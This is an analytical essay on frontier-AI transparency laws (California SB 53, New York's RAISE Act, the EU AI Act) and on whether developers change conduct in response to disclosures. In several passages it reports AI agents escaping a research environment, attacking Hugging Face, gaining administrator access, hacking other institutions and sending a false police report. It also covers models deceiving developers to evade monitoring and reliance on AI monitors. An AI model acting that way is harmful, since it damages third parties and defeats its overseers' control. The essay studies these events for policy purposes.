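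Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) presents disclosure as an interim step until governments, companies and researchers agree on safety standards. It argues that rigid standards would be counterproductive because methods for testing models become outdated within months. Published frameworks would help the public and policymakers tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones, and give policymakers evidence on whether to regulate further. A legal duty to disclose would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models become more powerful.

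Anthropic already published both documents, so such a rule would add little to its work and would bind competitors that published less. Large food companies had a similar reason to want nutrition labeling extended to exempt businesses. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the modest bills that matched industry practice became law and the strictest bills failed.

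### What California requires

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 145 days to reach that total. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

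| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days |
| Report on a new model | The public | At or before release |
| Summary of risks from using models inside the company | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Report of a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
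| Combined, anonymized summary of incidents | The legislature and governor | Yearly from January 2027 |

The framework must cover, among other things, the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its plans for incidents. It must also explain how the company protects a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The report on each new model summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information can serve as the report.

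Companies may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The internal-use summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as large, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

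### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it close to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish detailed risk documents and report safety incidents. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

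The bigger difference may be the regulator. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes broad rulemaking and enforcement powers for New York's Department of Financial Services, while California's incident reports go to an emergency-management office. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

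The European Union's AI Act relies more on officials to read what companies disclose. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but they need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. The act separately requires a public summary of each general-purpose model's training data.

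The European Commission has been able to fine frontier AI developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in Europe, while one violation in California would cost it at most $1 million.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to limit the state laws without replacing them. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The White House, which considers AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", also wants Congress to bar states from regulating it, according to Biometric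 Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Members of Congress have offered several versions of a national law. A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Those laws include a California rule that requires developers of every size to post summaries of their training data, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). A month later, the two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* reports that the bill would require safety frameworks and independent checks but give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

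A Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies, allowing the government to block unsafe models, and overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In late September, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the November elections. No federal law appears to have displaced the state laws by early December 2026. If Congress passes one, SB 53 will not apply where the federal law preempts it.

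### Results that readers cannot compare

Targeted transparency depends on standardized facts, but SB 53 standardizes only the topics developers report on. Its preamble calls for "standardized, and objective reporting", yet developers choose which tests to run, how to run them and which results count as dangerous. The 16-section safety data sheet has the same weakness, because common headings do not make the contents comparable. NHTSA, by contrast, measured every vehicle the same way.

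Suppose two developers test identical models on a set of hacking tasks, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. The first developer allows one attempt per task and reports a success rate of 20%. The second allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, it reports 89%:

1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89

A reader would think the second model is far more dangerous, but the developers' thresholds can give the opposite impression. If the first developer promises extra safeguards above 15% and the second promises them only above 95%, only the first has to add them, even though the models are the same.

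Regulators could prescribe one test, but they would have to choose it well and keep replacing it, because a star rating that every new model passes would help almost no one. Bommasani and colleagues write that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, and Anthropic's point that tests become outdated within months applies here too.

Letting companies choose their own thresholds also gives them a reason to make vague promises. A company that commits to a specific safeguard at a specific threshold can break the law by failing to apply it, while one that promises "appropriate measures" is much harder to catch in a violation. The duty to publish and justify material changes limits this somewhat, because outsiders can see when a company weakens a promise, but it doesn't help if the promise was vague from the start.

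### Models that cause harm before release

SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a model until its developer releases it, but a model can do damage while it is still being tested. The clearest example came in July 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

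OpenAI did not have to publish a report on these models because it had not released them. Its quarterly summary of the risks from internal use would have gone only to the Office of Emergency Services, and could have arrived long after the end of an attack that lasted less than three days.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack fell outside SB 53, so the incident rules did not help either. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Property damage counts only under the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk.

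A California State Assembly analysis shows that these limits were deliberate, since amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now calls the gap a mistake, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law.

A near miss is often more useful to an outsider than a disaster, because there is still time to respond. Under the present definitions, an official could receive every report the law requires and see few near misses. The public will know even less, because the yearly summary of incidents leaves out the companies' names, so buyers cannot use it to choose between them. Los Angeles County, by contrast, had each restaurant post its inspection grade in its window.

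### The risk to people who are not customers

Better tests and earlier reports would not solve the more basic problem that someone who chooses a safer AI developer gets almost none of the benefit. The victims of a severe AI accident could be anyone, whereas a car buyer who chooses a stable SUV lowers their own risk of dying in a rollover.

Invented figures show how weak the buyer's incentive can be. Suppose a risky developer has 10 million customers and a safer rival charges $24 a year more. If all the customers switched, the yearly chance of an accident costing $100 billion would fall from 1% to 0.5%. This would avoid an expected $500 million in harm each year, or $50 for each customer who switches:

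0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million

$500 million ÷ 10 million = $50

Each time a customer switches to the safer product, society gains $50 and the customer pays $24, so every customer ought to switch. But if the harm would be spread over 300 million people, the customer's own share of the $50 is less than a millionth of a dollar. Even a customer who reads and understands the framework therefore has no selfish reason to pay the $24.

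The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against five developers, alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. As targets of the agents, these organizations could not have protected themselves by buying from a different AI company.

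The most important users of these disclosures may therefore be people who care about the risk to the public or have a duty to reduce it, as with disclosures of factories' toxic releases.

### Who could use the disclosures

The table applies the conditions for users to the groups that might read the disclosures.

| Possible user | Value for their own goals | Arrives in time | Understandable | Available response |
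|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual customers | Low | At release, but away from the point of sale | Mostly not | Switch product |
| Business buyers | Moderate | Usually, though models change during a contract | With specialist staff | Switch supplier or negotiate |
| Investors | Moderate | When they appear in securities filings | With analysts' help | Refuse to buy, or sell |
| Insurers | High, up to the policy limit | At renewal | With specialists | Refuse cover or charge more |
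| Safety employees | High for those who care about the risk | Often before publication | Yes | Report, object or resign |
| Outside researchers and watchdogs | High | At release, not during internal use | Yes, apart from redactions | Publicize or complain |
| Legislators and regulators | High | Often too late | With expert staff | Investigate, sue or legislate |

Individual customers can switch, because several developers sell similar products, but the disclosures give them little reason to. Someone choosing a chatbot wants to know whether it gives good answers and keeps conversations private, while SB 53 covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. That doesn't show that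 worried people would read a safety framework, and there is no good public evidence that customers use these frameworks to choose between products.

Business buyers have more at stake, because a company that lets AI agents into its network could be harmed by them. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI's experimental agents even compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A large buyer also has security staff who can read a system card, and it spends enough to ask for more detail under a confidentiality agreement.

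Some employers switched to safer chemicals because of their suppliers' data sheets, but there seems to be no comparable evidence that companies have switched AI models because of what developers disclose. Researchers could ask companies whether they had ever rejected or replaced a model because of its system card. Procurement records would be better evidence, since a buyer may require a supplier to have a safety framework without anyone checking what it contains.

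### Investors and insurers

Investors already have a disclosure system designed to inform their decisions. Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement describing the risks, so investors can read about them before buying. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's amended registration statement of November 10, 2026, which warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the insurance industry could cover.

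That warning came from securities law, which protects shareholders, whose interests only partly match the public's. A person with $10,000 of shares can lose at most $10,000, whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Investors may therefore press a company to avoid lawsuits and outages but accept a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm others. SB 53 was not written for investors and does not count a fall in share prices as damage. No public evidence yet shows that frameworks or system cards have affected what investors pay.

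The filing was meant for investors, but within days the nonprofits that wanted a court order cited it as evidence for their claim that developers know their products are dangerous.

Insurers ought to make better use of disclosures than customers do, because they cover developers' liability for harm to outsiders. They employ specialists and can raise premiums each year for a company with weak safeguards. Private health insurers seem to have used hospital ratings in a similar way. But an insurer's financial interest also ends at the policy limit, and Anthropic's warning suggests that the worst accidents would cause losses far above any limit insurers could offer. Insurers also need comparable figures and a history of losses, and AI developers' disclosures provide neither. No available evidence shows that insurers base developers' premiums on the developers' safety frameworks.

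### Employees who know what the company promised

A public framework can help employees report violations, even though the people who handle these risks already know more about the technology than it contains. Once a company has published its promises and the law forbids it to break them, an employee who sees a skipped test can point to the specific promise that was broken. Anthropic relied on this effect when it proposed that the law forbid lying about a framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would apply.

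SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must give anyone who reports a concern a monthly update on what the company has done about it. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter.

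SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who reports that the company broke SB 53 can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation, although they may be the only independent people to examine a model before release.

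AI researchers can probably change employers more easily than most workers who handle chemicals, so their threats to resign are more credible. The attorney general's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". It is unclear whether the disclosure rules encouraged them to speak out. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized figures on whistleblower reports, which may show how many employees use the new channel.

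### Watchdogs and officials

In February 2026, about a week after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group alleged that the company had violated SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that the case could become the law's first test and that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The dispute shows that a small outside group can check a new model against the law within days. But the group cannot sue under SB 53, so it has to either persuade the attorney general to act or embarrass the company.

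Evaluators can also take what they know directly to lawmakers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has testified to Congress about how developers supervise models during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's statement that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models or on written instructions to restrain them. Someone who read only the developers' frameworks might not have learned this.

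Officials have the strongest powers, and they reacted forcefully to the Hugging Face attack. On August 3, attorneys general from 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on November 16.

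The attack seems to have prompted all this, rather than anything OpenAI had to publish. Bonta then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information. According to his complaint, the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It did tell his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations in an undecided case, but if they are accurate, an investigator with subpoena power knew much less than he needed to, and ordinary readers knew even less.

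Bonta sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He argues that the company misled the public by saying it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely, and that it broke its own internal policies. A published promise can therefore help a prosecutor even if no customer read it, because a court can compare it with the company's conduct.

Some official oversight is hidden from the public. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* describes a nonprofit's lawsuit against the Trump administration for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. Confidential review may be sensible when a report describes how to carry out an attack, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether officials read the reports, understood them or acted on them.

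### Whether a few expert users are enough

None of this would matter much if a few experts could read the disclosures and act on them for everyone else, as community groups and regulators did for mortgage borrowers. This is easier for AI in one respect, because so few companies build frontier models that one small organization could read every framework and system card. Experts can also allow for differences between tests that would mislead a customer, and many care about people who are not customers.

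Relying on expert readers is a good answer to the complaint that the public does not read the documents, but a weaker answer to the other problems. When companies produce results in different ways, experts cannot compare them without enough detail to adjust for the differences. Nor can they examine a model whose existence the developer has not announced. They also need some way to make the company respond. SB 53 does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, whereas banks needed permission to merge. The Senate draft's power to block releases would give experts a decision to influence, and the FRONTIER Act's independent checks would give them better evidence.

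Until then, expert users of SB 53 depend heavily on one attorney general and one emergency office. CalMatters (2025) quotes an expert who thinks the law's effect will depend on how agencies enforce it and what resources they have. New York's financial regulator and the EU's AI Office may scrutinize disclosures more closely, but New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the EU has had the power to fine developers only since August.

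## Whether frontier AI developers notice reactions and change what they do

When an expert objects to a safety framework or system card, the developer almost certainly hears about it. There are few frontier AI developers, journalists follow them closely, and their policy staff track lawmakers and critics. Customers' reactions are harder to interpret, because customers seldom explain why they leave. It is less clear whether criticism matters enough to developers, or comes early enough, to change what they do.

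### Lost sales with several causes

Anthropic published a long report on its models' risks in the middle of the third quarter of 2026. Even if the report had reduced that quarter's revenue by 1%, managers could not have distinguished the loss from the effects of other causes. Revenue was $16.8 billion, up $5.2 billion (45%) from the previous quarter, so a 1% loss would have been $168 million, or about 3% of the growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers that growth slow by the company's standards. He attributes the slowness to customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, several models that people disliked, and a strong new model from OpenAI, and mentions claims that the season also hurt sales.

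A dispute with the US government makes the figures still harder to interpret. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections. Those demands would be more informative than lost sales, because a customer who wants a new clause has to explain its concern.

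Developers have visibly answered researchers, evaluators, employees and officials. Five episodes from 2023 to 2026 show how far those answers went.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities began grading AI developers on their openness in 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its 100 indicators cover the data, labor and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). A company earns a point for each indicator that its disclosures satisfy.

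| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents that the researchers collected |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers wrote the other six |

The average score rose in 2024 largely because the companies were asked for information. On average, each company's report contained information on 16.6 indicators that it had never made public before. If each of those indicators earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, not far above the first year's. The index therefore caused companies to disclose more. But the 14 companies had agreed to take part, so their average probably overstates how open the industry was.

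The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. New low scorers explain only part of the decline. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and without them the average would still have been only about 46:

(13 × 40.69 − 2 × 14) ÷ 11 = 45.5

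Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers infer that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one. That would fit companies that fear embarrassment only until they look no worse than their rivals. Stanford HAI attributes the differences across all 13 companies mainly to how much each chose to prioritize transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

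Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open, especially about the resources behind their models. Customers may be the reason, since a business buyer might ask about training data for fear of a copyright suit. Companies that disclosed more for this reason would be responding to users, but not to concern about the severe risks that SB 53 addresses.

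The index also awards points for publishing information, regardless of what that information shows about safety. A higher score can therefore count as an effect in Fung and colleagues' sense even if no model has become less dangerous.

### Late model reports in 2025

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. The year before, it had promised governments that it would be open about how it assessed severe risks. Google told critics that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available.

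The card appeared in mid-April, about two months before general availability, and critics called it too thin to show how Google had tested the model. A longer technical report followed in June. Google published the card ahead of its own schedule, which suggests that it was responding to earlier criticism. However, Google had started selling access to a preview of the model in early April, and that alone might explain why it published the card early.

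Google later wrote its own submission on Gemini 2.5 for the 2025 index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Since January 2026, California has required a report at or before release, so publishing one on time is now weak evidence of how much a company cares about its reputation.

### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI greatly speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet it is if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise take two, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic's public position changed several times in three months.

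| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR published |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report puts the speedup at less than a factor of two |
| October 26 | Anthropic's share-offering document warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | An amended version adds that this has already happened, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
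| November 5 | METR publishes two reviews based on internal evidence |
| November 10 | A second amendment states that Anthropic has met the threshold |

In the version of the August report that it gave to METR, Anthropic was less sure than in the public version that the acceleration was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one set of figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

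The public statement was accurate in a narrow sense, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the uncertainty was far larger than the gap of 0.03. METR's own estimate from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. With that much uncertainty, a company can choose a figure that doesn't cross a threshold, much as some Massachusetts utilities could avoid a violation by taking extra samples. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this deliberately, and it gave METR the figures that METR used to criticize it.

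In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the months up to October. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Readers cannot check much of this because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

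Five days after these reviews, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but the reviews may not have caused the announcement. Anthropic had already warned on November 2 that it might soon do so, and public reaction to METR's findings cannot explain a change made before those findings were published. Anthropic may have anticipated that reaction, because it had the right to redact METR's text and so presumably read it beforehand. Investors can also sue over a misleading statement in a share offering, which gave Anthropic a separate reason to be careful. Or Anthropic and METR may have reached similar conclusions from the same data.

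Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company made its most important statement about the threshold in a document that securities law required, which suggests that its duties to investors mattered at least as much as its voluntary safety reporting.

Earlier reviews give clearer evidence that Anthropic revises its documents after an expert has read them. METR (2026) reviewed a February 11 version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, then a March 3 version, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later one. In May, METR (2026) again wrote two reviews, one of a report as it stood and one allowing for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR thought that even with those changes, Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research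 before fully automating it. In its August report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration, but METR disputed how Anthropic described the result.

METR's access has improved too. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the August report, drew only on the report itself. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff, and METR could disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions.

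All these changes affect what Anthropic writes and who can read it. Evidence of changed conduct is harder to find. Anthropic's policy describes what the company plans to do when it meets the threshold, including recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and models. But in the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

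Preparing such reports may help a company find its own mistakes, as signing pollution reports did for some executives. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. It is unclear whether work on the report uncovered the gap. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

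### An alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. They disagreed over whether OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against misbehavior by GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring them only for models that could also act independently for long periods. The Midas Project replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

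In a noncommittal public response, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's laws. No action under SB 53 over the model appears to have become public by early December. The attorney general's November suit concerns the later Hugging Face attack and relies on other laws.

On May 28, three months after the complaint, OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. It kept its older Preparedness Framework to cover its overall approach, including practices beyond what the law requires.

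This separation could reduce OpenAI's legal risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and OpenAI could argue that only the Governance Framework counts, so breaking a promise made only in the other document would not violate the act. But the complaint may have had nothing to do with the change, since a company covered by two new laws has an ordinary reason to write one document that addresses both. To show that OpenAI was retreating, a critic would need to find specific commitments that it left out of the Governance Framework to avoid being bound by them.

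### OpenAI's pauses and its new safety rules

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it had paused some AI training for two weeks and was adding safeguards. This was an expensive change in conduct. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the compute figure for the monitoring in its title.

OpenAI announced the safeguards about a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face and two weeks after 15 states demanded answers. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had underscored the urgency (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also attributed the safeguards to its conclusion that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development. The company says Astra took no part in the attack.

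If that explanation is right, a published promise helped cause the pause. Ignoring the promise would have embarrassed OpenAI, and since January it might also have broken California law. But outsiders could not know how OpenAI rated an unreleased model, so they could not have held it to the promise at that moment. An unpublished company rule might have had the same result. The attack explains the pause at least as well, because it had just shown what such models could do.

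Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework it had followed, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November it announced that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that staff had to review a model before moving it from research to internal use or release. Because these rules address failures that OpenAI had just experienced, incidents explain the timing and content of the changes better than readers' reactions to a framework or system card do.

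Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued against a similar pause, citing its own 186-page risk report as evidence that it did not need to stop work on its most capable models while its safeguards held. METR later agreed that the risk from automated research was low, which gives this argument some support. Even so, publishing a detailed report exposes a company to criticism but also gives it material to defend what it already does.

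### Whether enforceable promises become weaker

A law that makes companies keep their published promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to commit to delaying any model that fails a certain test. It expects a 10% chance that the promise will force a one-month delay, which would cost $500 million. These figures are invented, but California does have a maximum fine of $1 million for a violation.

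Expected cost of keeping the promise: 0.1 × $500 million = $50 million

Expected cost of breaking it and paying one fine: 0.1 × $1 million = $0.1 million

If the company intends to keep its promises, it has a strong reason to avoid making this one, with or without a disclosure law. The fine alone adds little, since $1 million is about eight minutes of sales at the rate of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Other consequences of breaking a promise matter more, such as the much larger European fines, lawsuits under consumer law and reputational damage.

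Anthropic's policy is the clearest example of a weaker promise. By September 2026 the company had removed its pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

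That wording suggests competition was the reason, because a company that stops alone falls behind rivals that continue. Legal risk could have contributed, but Anthropic would have had the same competitive reason to drop the pledge without SB 53. OpenAI's two frameworks are equally ambiguous.

Researchers could test the effect of SB 53 by counting the specific, checkable commitments in each company's framework before and after the law took effect in January 2026. The comparison group would be smaller developers that publish frameworks even though the law does not require them to. If only the large companies' frameworks became vaguer, the law would be a likely cause. But there are so few companies in each group that one firm's change of policy could decide the result.

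One reply to this worry is that weak promises also draw criticism. On November 18, shortly before Anthropic's planned share offering, a group that included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl accused the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement* of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the center's support, and the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) appeared the same day.

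The reply is only partly convincing. Critics could notice the weaker pledge because the policy was public, and they chose a moment when Anthropic had much to lose. But by early December Anthropic had shown no sign of restoring the pledge, and it can question the motives of some signatories because they run other technology companies. A company whose promises were vague from the start would also have attracted less criticism.

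### Pressure to respond and pressure to keep going

Employees may have the most direct influence, because developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of recklessly rushing to build models that improve themselves. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning. Professional pride may motivate some of them, as it seems to have motivated Pennsylvania's surgeons. But no public evidence shows that Anthropic changed its plans because of the resignation.

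Investors will have little control over Anthropic even if they read every disclosure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by its founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders who dislike a risk report can sell but cannot outvote the founders. Once shares trade, researchers could check whether their price moves when a system card or an outside review comes out, which would be better evidence than anything available now.

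The prospect of stricter laws also gives developers a reason to respond, and it may matter more than the current fines. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules and four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Supporting a bill costs much less than delaying a model, and OpenAI may also want rules that bind its rivals or hope to shape laws it expects to pass anyway.

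A developer can respond to critics by pressuring them. In October 2025, a member of a three-person nonprofit that had worked on SB 53 publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by writing it, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had certainly noticed the group, which used its disclosures, and if the accusation is accurate, it responded by making the group's work harder.

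Competition is the strongest pressure on developers not to change what they do. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-offering document as describing a business that depends on AI improving AI and will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. All the frontier companies have signed a letter in favor of "pacing" AI development, according to Axios, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has stopped. They are in a similar position to the restaurant chains that would not advertise their hygiene alone. A rule that made every company slow down would remove the disadvantage of doing so, whereas a disclosure rule leaves a company that slows down by itself at a disadvantage.

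Developers can change a model or its safeguards in weeks, much faster than a car manufacturer can redesign an SUV. The research they are supposed to control also moves quickly. METR published its criticism 113 days after July 15, the date of the models it assessed. If progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic would have made about seven and a half months of progress at the old rate in that time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the redacted evidence.

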